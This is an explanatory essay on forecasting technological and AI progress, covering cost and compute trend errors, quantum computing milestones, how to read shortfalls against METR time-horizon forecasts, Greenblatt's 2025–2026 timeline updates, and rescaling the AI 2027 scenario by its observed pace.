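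The reason is that cumulative production usually grows smoothly and almost exponentially, which is when the two laws agree. It is a running total, so one good or bad year hardly changes it. If yearly production grows by about 10% a year with random swings of 10 percentage points, the growth of the total swings by only about 2 points. For solar modules, cumulative production grew by 0.318 log units a year. Multiplying by 0.38 gives a predicted price fall of 0.121, the same as the observed trend.

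So when both laws give the same date, one does not independently confirm the other. Neither predicts a shock that raises costs without disrupting production.

If a government deliberately increased production, the laws would give different forecasts. Wright's law would predict faster progress, provided that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues point out that nobody has established this, and that lower costs may also raise production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. They also warn that their data come from published studies of experience curves and are probably a biased sample.

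Their analysis provides a little more evidence that shocks persist. They ran several tests of whether costs return to the line that Wright's law predicts, and the results generally suggested that costs don't. They call these tests preliminary, again because the series are short.

### AI training compute after 2018

Hindcasts average over thousands of forecasts, so they don't show how any single forecast went wrong. Growth in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model) is a useful case because forecasters had an early trend and can now compare it with later growth.

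In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. OpenAI warned that no one could tell from past growth how long the trend would last. But it thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon, because companies could afford many more chips.

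The cost figures in the same article implied that the trend couldn't last long. OpenAI believed the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and it put the world's total hardware budget at a trillion dollars a year. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows nearly twelvefold each year. Even if chips doubled in performance per dollar every 18 months, spending per run would have to grow about sevenfold each year. Starting from $5 million, spending would reach a trillion dollars in a little over six years.

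Growth in training compute stalled almost immediately. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown several hundredfold.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems, while OpenAI's analysis had used 15. For the period OpenAI studied, the larger sample gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had described that period correctly. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the longer-run estimate of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022.

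They also suggest why the early estimate was so fast. In late 2015 a few large companies began training systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other notable models. Fitting a single line to both groups makes a one-time jump in budgets look like rapid growth. Without the largest systems, the doubling time for OpenAI's period rises to 4.5 months. After 2015, the training compute of the largest systems doubled about every 10 months. Sevilla and colleagues picked out this group by eye before choosing a statistical cut-off, and they aren't confident that it is a separate trend.

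Since 2020, training compute for leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to the largest systems stood at about 3 × 10²³ at the end of 2017, nearly eleven doublings lower.

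If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as in OpenAI's trend, a training run of Grok 4's size would have arrived around the end of 2020. It arrived four and a half years later, so a three-year forecast would have been off by more than its own length. Roughly half of the delay came from the stall before GPT-3, and the rest from slower growth afterwards. Compute never returned to OpenAI's trend line, which fits the random walk better than the trend-stationary model. But the error formula would also have been too optimistic, because it assumes that the underlying growth rate stays the same.

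The current trend may be approaching a limit too. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects companies to reach that length around 2027. After that, they would have to add chips faster to keep up the pace.

### Quantum computing after 2020

Forecasters had much less data on quantum computing. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are error-prone. Engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit, so progress depends on both the number of qubits and their error rate.

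Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, combined the two into one index. If p is the chance of an error in an operation on two qubits, then:

> logical qubits = physical qubits ÷ [1 + 4 × log(√10 × p ÷ 10⁻¹⁸) ÷ log(0.01 ÷ p)]²

A logical qubit with the required error rate of 10⁻¹⁸ takes about 4,000 physical qubits if their error rate is 0.1%, and 900 if it is 0.01%. As the physical error rate approaches 1%, the number needed grows without limit because error correction stops working.

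One forecast of progress in quantum computing used two milestones. The first was one logical qubit, which would show that error correction works, and the second was 4,100 logical qubits, enough to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. The forecast combined projections from exponential trends fitted to record qubit counts and record error rates for superconducting machines.

| Milestone | Median date | 90% interval |
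| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 logical qubit | early 2030 | early 2026 to early 2033 |
| 4,100 logical qubits | early 2050 | mid-2039 to mid-2058 |

Sevilla and Riedel thought these dates were optimistic, partly because they doubted that error rates could keep falling exponentially. Experts surveyed in 2019 were even more optimistic, with half thinking it likely that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2035.

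Sevilla and Riedel's intervals probably understate the total uncertainty. They come from refitting the lines to random resamples of the data, which covers uncertainty about the slope, like the τ²/m term, but leaves out shocks that accumulate. Sevilla and Riedel wanted to use Farmer and Lafond's random walk, but the index had a value for only 12 machines, and nobody had extended the method to two quantities at once. A typical fit used 11 record qubit counts and only 6 record error rates. Using only data from 2014 onwards gave much earlier dates.

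They also ran a small hindcast, in which 9 of 10 results fell inside the 90% intervals, about as many as expected. But the ten forecasts overlapped and covered only four years of records, so the test was very unlikely to reveal a problem with forecasts 10 to 30 years ahead.

Both median dates are still in the future, so it is too early to score the forecast, but later events have raised doubts about the milestones. In December 2024, Google reported that its 105-qubit chip, Willow, had passed an important test of error correction, because its logical qubits made fewer errors when they contained more physical qubits. Willow's error rate was about 0.3%, which gives it less than a hundredth of a logical qubit on Sevilla and Riedel's index. A forecaster could reasonably say either that error correction had been shown to work five years before the median date or that it was still far off.

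The number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 also fell. At an error rate of 0.1%, 4,100 logical qubits correspond to about 16 million physical ones. In May 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that fewer than a million would be enough, mainly because of better algorithms and error correction. That is at least four fewer doublings, so the date could move earlier by years even if the hardware stayed on its trend.

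### What cost records show about AI capability

The cost records give a forecaster a rough idea of how large an error to expect. At METR's November 2026 doubling time for AI time horizons, 3.6 months, a milestone five doublings away would arrive in 18 months. If the forecaster has three years of data and AI is as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit between noise and speed of improvement implies for such a fast technology, the standard error is about 14 months. The curve they fitted to the same relationship gives 7 months.

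Neither figure is reliable, because time horizons have been growing much faster than any of the 53 technologies in the data. They have grown by about 2.3 log units a year, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53. But the calculation suggests that an error of half a year or more would be normal for such a forecast, even with the right curve and milestone.

Measurement makes the comparison harder. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product every year, so its cost is comparable over time. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that many other products changed in ways that a unit cost misses, such as a transistor that also became faster. AI time horizons have a further problem. If a model scores too low because of an unlucky set of tasks, that error won't carry over to the next model's score, but if the model is weak because a training method has stopped working, the next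 one may well be weak too. AI capability data therefore contain both temporary and lasting shocks, which are difficult to tell apart in a short series.

Records of cost and compute also measure only the inputs to AI, so even a perfect forecast of them could miss a change in how fast capabilities improve. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020, but progress on its capabilities index rose from about 6 points a year to 14 when reasoning models arrived.

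## What an early shortfall does to later dates

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 1 hour and a forecaster expects it to double every 6 months. The milestone is 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. That is ten doublings away, so the forecast date is month 60. The forecast time horizon for month 12 is 4 hours, but the measured value is 2 hours.

The measurement is one doubling short, but the effect on the date depends on the cause. The milestone could still arrive in month 60, or it could slip to month 66 or month 120.

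### Three readings of the same gap

The gap may be noise. If the test result was low by chance and the true time horizon at month 12 is 4 hours, the remaining eight doublings take 48 months and the milestone still arrives in month 60, as forecast. A real setback also leaves that date unchanged if the technology later returns to its old trend line, as the trend-stationary model assumes. On this reading, the measurements should catch up, rising from 2 hours at month 12 to 16 hours at month 24, which is three doublings in a year instead of the usual two.

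The gap may be a level shortfall, meaning that the true time horizon is 2 hours but growth from here on is as fast as predicted. This could happen if a company opened a data centre six months late and then carried on as before. The nine remaining doublings take 54 months, so the milestone arrives in month 66. The random walk with drift treats every gap this way.

The gap may instead be a rate shortfall. In that case, the time horizon took 12 months to double rather than 6, and it will keep doubling every 12 months. The remaining nine doublings will take 108 months, so the milestone will arrive in month 120.

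| Milestone | Date if the gap is noise | Date if it is a level shortfall | Date if it is a rate shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | month 18 | month 24 | month 36 |
| 64 hours | month 36 | month 42 | month 72 |
| 1,024 hours | month 60 | month 66 | month 120 |

For the general rules, let D be the predicted doubling time, k the number of doublings missed so far, and N the number of doublings between the starting level and the milestone. Let p be the pace multiplier, the observed speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. Then:

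> level shortfall: delay = k × D
>
> rate shortfall: delay = N × D × (1 ÷ p − 1)

With a level shortfall, missing one doubling delays the milestone by 6 months, whether the milestone is 8 hours or 1,024. With a rate shortfall, every remaining doubling also takes longer. At month 12, progress is already 6 months behind the forecast, and each of the remaining nine doublings will add another 6 months, for a total delay of 60 months.

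In between are slowdowns that last for a while and then end. If progress runs at pace p for a certain period and then returns to the predicted rate,

> delay = (1 − p) × length of the slow period

If progress runs at half the forecast speed, a slow period that ends at month 12 delays the milestone by 6 months, and one that ends at month 24 delays it by 12. If the slow period lasts until the milestone arrives in month 120, the delay is 60 months. A level shortfall can therefore be a rate shortfall that has ended, and the forecaster is guessing how long the slow period will last.

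The same formula works for bursts of fast growth. *METR Time Horizons* considers two years in which time horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every 7. The pace multiplier is 2, so the delay is minus 24 months. Later milestones then arrive two years early, even if growth returns to its old rate after the burst.

### Errors in the starting value

The gap at month 12 could also come from a measurement error at month 0. Suppose the system measured at 1 hour really had a time horizon of half an hour, and that horizon then doubled twice in a year, as predicted, to reach 2 hours. The milestone is eleven doublings from the true starting level, so it arrives in month 66, as with any other level shortfall. But the forecaster sees growth from 1 hour to 2, which looks like half the predicted speed.

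The table follows this case through later measurements, with the pace always calculated from month 0.

| Month | Forecast | Measured | Apparent pace | Arrival if that pace continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 0.50 | month 120 |
| 24 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 0.75 | month 80 |
| 36 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 0.83 | month 72 |
| 48 | 256 hours | 128 hours | 0.88 | month 69 |

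Overestimating the starting level by e doublings lowers the apparent pace at time t by e × D ÷ t, so the error is largest early on and shrinks slowly. In this case, the forecast date would move from month 60 to month 120 and then move earlier again by more than four years, even though the technology's growth rate never changed. An apparent pace that keeps rising towards 1 suggests that the starting level was overestimated, while one that stays near 0.5 suggests that growth is slow.

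Forecasters who start from a record score are especially likely to make this mistake. When several systems are close together and the measurements are noisy, the highest score is probably due partly to luck. Starting from a fitted line reduces the problem, as does leaving out month 0 and calculating growth between two later measurements.

An error that changes every measurement by the same factor, such as the systematic error in human completion times that ErnestScribbler considered, cancels when the forecaster divides a later measurement by the starting value. This no longer works if the two values come from different sets of tasks.

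### Gaps that depend on the day

AI capability rises in steps, because the best available model stays the same until a company releases a better one. Suppose companies release a model every 6 months and each one lands exactly on the predicted line. Just before the month-12 release, the best model is still the one from month 6, with a time horizon of 2 hours, while the line has almost reached 4 hours. The month-12 release closes the gap. Between releases, the shortfall in doublings can reach the release interval divided by the doubling time, even when the technology is exactly on schedule.

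METR put GPT-5 on its chart on 6 August 2025 at 138 minutes, and no model beat it for 15 weeks. On 18 November, a forecaster would have seen no progress since the summer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was added the next day at 173 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed on 19 December at 289 minutes, by which point the record had more than doubled in a month.

Testing adds its own delays. METR warns that a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it, and that it skips some releases, so its list may not include all of the most capable models.

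The usual remedy is to compare each record-setting model with the predicted line on its release date. This can hide a real slowdown, because a late model isn't on the chart until it is released. Several months without a new record are weak evidence of slower growth, but the evidence becomes stronger once the wait is clearly longer than the usual interval between records.

### When AI speeds up its own development

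So far, growth in the example hasn't depended on how capable AI already is. Suppose instead that AI starts to speed up research when its time horizon reaches 64 hours, so that each later doubling takes 3 months rather than 6. The forecast time horizon is then 64 hours in month 36 and 1,024 hours in month 48.

In this case, a level shortfall of 6 months still delays later milestones by exactly 6 months, even though the acceleration also comes later. AI reaches 64 hours in month 42, speeds up, and reaches 1,024 hours in month 54. If the speed of progress depends only on the level of capability, a level shortfall moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape.

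The gap grows when measured in doublings. In month 48 the forecast is 1,024 hours and the delayed path is at 256, so it is two doublings short, up from one. A forecaster could easily mistake this for a rate shortfall. Measuring the gap in months avoids that mistake. The forecast reached 256 hours in month 42, so the delayed path is still 6 months behind.

The delay does grow if some inputs depend on the date rather than on earlier progress. Computing power, for example, depends on budgets and chip factories. Suppose its growth slows in month 48 and doublings go back to taking 6 months. In the original forecast, the milestone arrives that month, just before the slowdown. The delayed path still needs two doublings, which now take 12 months instead of 6, so it arrives in month 60 and the 6-month shortfall becomes a 12-month delay.

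AI might also turn out to be less useful for research than the forecaster assumed. If the speed-up begins at 128 hours instead of 64, the milestone arrives in month 51 instead of 48. Progress would match the forecast exactly until month 36, so the forecaster could not detect the problem from the capability chart before then. Forecasters need separate evidence for this link from capability to research labour in Davidson's account of the feedback loop, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers' work.

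When the shortfall is in the rate of progress, the delay depends on which part of the process is slow. If everything runs at half speed, including the part driven by AI, the milestone moves from month 48 to month 96. If progress runs at half speed only until AI takes over, the milestone moves to month 84.

### How long it takes to tell

The three readings lead to different measurements later on.

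| Month | If the gap was noise | If it was a level shortfall | If it was a rate shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 24 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 8 hours |

How soon a forecaster can tell them apart depends on how large the measurement errors are. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR put its error bars at about a factor of 2 in each direction, and wider for the newest models. These are 95% intervals, so the standard error is about half a doubling, and a result one doubling too low would occur by chance about one time in 40.

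Noise is the easiest explanation to check. Testers can run the same system on more tasks, which takes weeks, or the forecaster can wait for the next model or two. If the new measurements are still below the forecast, the shortfall is probably real. Re-testing the month-0 system on the same tasks would also reveal any error in the starting value.

Telling a level shortfall from a rate shortfall takes much longer. The two paths coincide at month 12 and then diverge by only one doubling a year. The forecaster estimates growth after month 12 from the difference between two measurements, which has a standard error of about 0.7 doublings if their errors are independent. The paths are two standard errors apart after 17 months, in month 29. Measuring every three months and fitting a line brings this forward only to month 27, because measurements in the middle of the period add little information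 about the slope. METR notes that different models share some of the error, so comparisons between them are a little more precise.

A smaller slowdown is harder to detect. At 80% of the predicted pace, the milestone would arrive in month 75, a delay of more than a year, but by the same standard two measurements wouldn't detect the slower pace until month 54.

These figures assume that the underlying growth is perfectly smooth. If lasting shocks also shift the level by half a doubling in a typical year, the wait grows from 17 months to 24. Farmer and Lafond found a relationship between how fast a technology improves and how noisy its progress is. For a technology improving this fast, that relationship would imply shocks of about 1.5 doublings a year and a wait of almost ten years, far longer than the original forecast. The relationship comes from much slower technologies, so it may badly overstate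 the noise in AI. Even so, 17 months is closer to a minimum than to a typical wait.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed gives some idea of how precisely a year of good data can measure a change in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty for the speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones.) In the example, the nine doublings left at month 12 would take 42 months at the low end of that range and 18 at the high end.

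A forecaster who finds the cause of a shortfall may be able to tell a fixed delay from a slower rate of growth without waiting for another year of measurements. A late data centre suggests a fixed delay, provided that the next one is on time. A lasting cut in the growth of research budgets suggests a slower rate. Forecasters outside the company may not be able to find the cause.

### Greenblatt's update in August 2025

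Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting larger training runs. He wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this could have produced an 8-hour time horizon by August. When GPT-5 came out, METR measured its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of that.

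He took 8 hours seriously as a possibility, but it was not his central forecast. His prediction for GPT-5 was much closer. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* describes it as 15 minutes less than twice o3's time horizon, or about 2 hours 49 minutes.

METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 was about 1 to 4.5 hours, so measurement noise didn't seem to explain the gap to 8 hours. Progress was still about 50% faster than it had historically been. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But the large jump that would have taken AI well above the trend hadn't happened.

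Missing that jump is closest to a level shortfall. At doubling times between 135 and 210 days, 1.8 doublings take 8 to 12 months.

Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. His earlier forecast rose by about 6 percentage points a year between those dates, so the 10-point drop for 2029 is equivalent to a delay of roughly a year and a half, and the 5-point drop for 2033 to a delay of roughly ten months. He mostly reduced the probability of the fastest scenarios and changed the rest of the forecast little. A lower growth rate would instead have delayed the later date more.

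He also saw some evidence for fast progress in the 2025 data, because growth at or above the old trend made it less likely that AI had been approaching a plateau since GPT-4. He thought this might be a reason to raise the 2033 probability, but that it didn't outweigh the absence of unusually fast progress.

For the next two years he expected AI's time horizon to double about every 170 days, slower than in 2025 so far. He thought the faster growth might have been a one-time gain that came with o3 in April, with progress since then closer to the historical rate. At 170 days per doubling, AI would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks in about four years. He expected it to take at least another year before AI could fully automate research engineering, and then perhaps 3 to 18 months before it could automate the rest of AI research. He based these last two estimates on judgement, and the time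 horizon trend provided little evidence for them.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. In the comments at Redwood Research (2025), Greenblatt replied that most of his update came from what had happened so far that year, and that GPT-5's release was just the occasion for writing it up. This answers the objection to the conclusion about the missing jump, because a jump would have shown up in some company's model. It is a weaker defense of the idea that growth had slowed since o3, because GPT-5 was the main evidence for that.

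### The following year

When METR re-tested GPT-5 on its expanded set of tasks in January 2026, the gap to 8 hours shrank from 1.8 doublings to 1.2, so more than a third of the shortfall disappeared without any change in the model. The upper end of the new 95% interval was exactly 8 hours. The comparison is inexact because Greenblatt had made his guess with the old tasks in mind.

The new tasks also weakened the case for a one-time gain. METR posted its o3 and GPT-5 results 112 days apart. The table shows the doubling time that METR's figures imply for that period.

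| Figures used | o3 | GPT-5 | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tasks | 94 minutes | 138 minutes | 202 days |
| Expanded tasks | 121 minutes | 214 minutes | 136 days |
| o3 on the original tasks, GPT-5 on the expanded ones | 94 minutes | 214 minutes | 94 days |

Growth after o3 looked like the historical rate on the original tasks, as Greenblatt suspected, but on the expanded tasks it matched the faster rate he had reported for 2025 as a whole. Two models are too few to establish a rate on either set, so the August data were compatible with both views. The last row shows the error that comes from mixing the two sets.

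Greenblatt changed his mind in February and March 2026. He explained in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026; SWE means software engineering) that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both been well above his expectations. He didn't think this alone was much reason to update, since some models are bound to be large jumps, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. He now put the 2025 doubling time at about 3.5 months (107 days), a fifth shorter than his August estimate for the same year.

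He raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The end of 2028 is the same deadline as the start of 2029, so this reversed his August cut after about seven months and left him slightly above his original 25%.

The trend was only part of his reason. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, if the results were easy and cheap to check and the work didn't need new ideas. He now thought the 50% time horizon for such tasks was around 20 times METR's figure, up from the 4 times or so he had previously expected. By his new estimate, he had set the level 2.3 doublings too low, a larger error than the August shortfall and in the opposite direction. He was less impressed by AI's judgement, which he thought was improving substantially more slowly.

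More useful AI also speeds up AI research, and Greenblatt warned against counting this twice. His forecast already assumed that progress would accelerate as AI approached full automation. Finding that AI was further along than he had thought was a reason to expect that acceleration sooner, but not to add a second one.

His 170-day doubling time was too long, but this took a while to become clear. Applied to METR's revised figure for GPT-5, it gives 8 hours for 20 February 2026, when METR posted its estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That estimate's wide interval easily includes 8 hours. For March, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, his doubling time gives about 9 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a lower limit of 8.5 hours for that model, so his figure is only just above it.

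By November the difference was easier to see. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that, in METR's new results, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At 170 days per doubling, the time horizon would have been about 24 hours by METR's update on 20 November, and GPT-6 Astra had already been out for some weeks. Because METR had changed its tasks again, this one comparison is weaker evidence than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, which reflects the trend across many models.

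By 20 November 2026, progress had made up most of the apparent shortfall of August 2025. If AI's time horizon had reached 8 hours in August 2025 and then doubled every 170 days, it would have been about 55 hours by that date. A working week is about 40 hours, which is less than half a doubling below 55.

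## Rescaling a scenario by its observed pace

Greenblatt revised his forecast by judgement. The AI Futures Project has used a more mechanical method alongside its other forecasts. It estimates how fast AI is actually progressing relative to the AI 2027 scenario, then stretches or compresses the scenario's remaining dates to match.

*AI 2027* suits this method because it is unusually specific. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario one period at a time and attached numbers, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, to many of its events. The story starts in April 2025. Around the beginning of 2027 the leading company fully automates its coding, and during that year its AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every kind of intellectual work. The Project calls the period from automated coding to superintelligence the takeoff.

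### From a scenario to a pace multiplier

The method has four steps:

1. Write a detailed, dated scenario of how you expect things to go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the scenario or going somewhere else. If they are following it, estimate how fast.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the scenario accordingly.

The third step produces the pace multiplier. For a single prediction, the multiplier is the time the scenario takes to reach today's observed value, divided by the real time that has passed. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out and at $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario has a company reaching $500 billion in June 2025. That is two to three months of scenario time against six months of real time, so the multiplier for valuation is between a third and a half.

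### The February 2026 grading

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025 and estimated that overall progress had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
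| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | Depends on which curve counts as the prediction | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Close to most of them | Mostly on pace |
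| Uplift in AI software research | 1.9 by the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025, about what the Project had assumed for April | 0.17 |

The largest training run was the possible exception on computing power. The Project's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger run than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but companies disclose too little for the Project to rule it out.

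The Project judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule. AI agents had arrived but struggled to win widespread use, as in the scenario, and coding agents were changing how programmers worked. The race between companies was closer than in the scenario, with a lead of perhaps two months at most instead of three to nine.

Even progress on a single benchmark can be measured in different ways. Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% on SWE-bench covers only 2.5 of the 13 points that the scenario expected by mid-2025. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, or 9 of the 13 points in about twice the time, which is still slower than predicted but much closer. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from October 2025, credited Opus 4.1 with 80% because it counted results in which the model makes many parallel attempts and submits the best one. It concluded that the scenario's predictions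 for August had come true about a month late. Several readers thought this generous, and one questioned whether scores from parallel attempts should count at all.

### Converting the pace into dates

If one multiplier p applies to the whole scenario, then:

> new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) ÷ p

The takeoff in AI 2027 runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after April 2025. Dividing these figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to May 2029. The AI Futures Project reported this range as "late-2027 to mid-2029". The start moves by 11 months and the end by 17, so the takeoff would begin at about the time it ends in the original scenario.

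Dividing by p assumes that the whole gap comes from a slower pace that will continue. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered just under six months of the scenario, leaving the world about three months behind. If that gap were a fixed delay, the takeoff would start around April 2027 instead of December 2027. One year of data isn't enough to tell which is right, so the eight-month difference comes from the method's assumption.

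It is also easy to confuse two meanings of "33% slower", which can mean taking 33% longer or progressing at a 33% lower rate. In the discussion under *Checking in on AI-2027*, its author used the first meaning. Events expected after four months had taken five, so the author called progress 25% slower, a pace of 0.8, and moved the start of the takeoff from 21 months to 26. For a world that was 33% slower, the author gave 28 months, or August 2027. One of the critics also said 33% slower, but used the second meaning, because SWE-bench scores were rising by 2 points a month when the scenario needed 3. That is a pace of 0.67, which turns 21 months into 31.5 and puts the takeoff in November 2027.

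The forecast also depends on when the milestone occurs in the scenario. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote in April that a pace of about 65% would bring the Automated Coder in 2028, although the formula gives December 2027. He may have been counting from a slightly later event. The scenario's superhuman coder, a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, arrives in March 2027, 23 months after the starting date, and dividing those 23 months by 0.65 moves it to March 2028.

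### Allowing for slower growth in inputs

The Project did not expect 65% to last. It expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years, which would slow the growth of what it calls effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic improvements.

It estimated the effect with the AI Futures Model, its simulation of AI research. It first chose settings that made the takeoff run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if inputs kept growing as before. Adding the expected slowdown, with everything else unchanged, moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and building better chips, which would have shortened the takeoff.

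Those dates imply a falling multiplier. For the takeoff to start in mid-2028, the remaining 15 months of the scenario would have to take 30 months, a pace of about 0.5, and the takeoff would then go slightly slower than that. So the Project's adjustment already doesn't assume a single pace, though it varies the pace only for reasons the Project could foresee.

### The August 2026 regrading

Six months later the picture had improved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They used 75% for their main calculation, with dates written as decimal years:

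> 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 = 2027.58

That puts the Automated Coder around the start of August 2027, which they describe as mid-2027. At 60%, the same formula gives early 2028. At the ends of their range, it gives October 2027 for 70% and March 2027 for 90%.

The two gradings aren't directly comparable, because the AI Futures Project changed the list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, since their dates had passed. The benchmark predictions included SWE-bench, one of the worst results in February, and removing a low grade raises the average even if progress hasn't sped up. Removing the compute predictions, which were mostly on pace, would lower the average. The Project also split uplift into two measures, one for publicly available AI and one for AI inside the companies, and left out its prediction about the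 largest Chinese company's computing power for lack of data.

If the figures are comparable despite this, real progress covered about six months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025, and about twelve in the sixteen and a half months to mid-August 2026. The pace in 2026 alone would then be about 0.87 times the scenario's. A forecaster who expected that pace to continue would put the Automated Coder in June 2027. The formula gives August because it uses the average pace since April 2025, which includes the slower months of 2025.

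The largest miss in August was public attention to AI, which the scenario tracked with a survey question whose results had not changed. The Project wondered whether this was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. Either way, public attention has little to do with how soon a company can automate its programmers, so it is odd to let it affect the predicted date.

The Project thought the qualitative predictions in the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but those in the mid-2026 section had not. In that section, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and strongly backs efforts to acquire computing power, and the Project saw no sign of either. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind, close to the measured gap of seven.

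Kokotajlo gave the rescaled date only a little weight, moving his forecast for the Automated Coder one month earlier because of it and otherwise relying on the Project's model. He was struck that the rescaling roughly agreed with three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. But the grading of AI 2027 also uses these measures, so a misleading trend in any of them would affect both the rescaled date and the methods it is compared with. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between unrelated methods.

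### How to average the grades

The February figure of 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. The AI Futures Project first averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute or uplift, and then combined the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians. Giving every prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

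The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. Applying the formula to each average gives these dates.

| Way of averaging | Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By category, lowest result | 0.58 | April 2028 | November 2029 |
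| The Project's headline figure | 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| By prediction, mean | 0.75 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| By prediction, median | 0.84 | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The same 15 results therefore put the start of the takeoff anywhere in an eleven-month span. The Project preferred categories because it was mainly unsure how capable AI would be for a given amount of compute, and it could track capability directly. There is also a statistical reason to prefer categories, which is that the seven predictions about compute are not independent. One late data centre could affect several of them.

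Averaging by category has its own weakness, because a category may rest on a single shaky number, as uplift did. In an average of six categories, changing one grade from 0.17 to 1 raises the mean by 0.14, enough to turn 0.65 into 0.79. Uplift arguably deserves extra weight, because AI speeding up AI research drives the scenario's takeoff. A reader of the February grading made roughly this point, and added that the evidence on uplift was very thin. Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate, but they have no basis in how the takeoff works.

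### The mis-drawn time-horizon curve

A scenario's grade can depend heavily on the path it takes to its milestone, as the time-horizon grade shows. The 80% time-horizon curve on AI 2027's chart rose too steeply in 2025. The team had drawn it using a shortcut in which each doubling took 15% less time than the last, a figure they chose so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at roughly the right date. They had intended to replace it with a run of the forecasting model but ran out of time.

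Progress in 2025 ran at 0.66 times the pace that curve predicted. For a fairer comparison, the AI Futures Project took a typical run of its April 2025 model from among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Adjusted for METR's new set of tasks, progress ran at 1.04 times that run's pace. The Project added that a prediction made with its newer model would have scored between 0.66 and 1.04.

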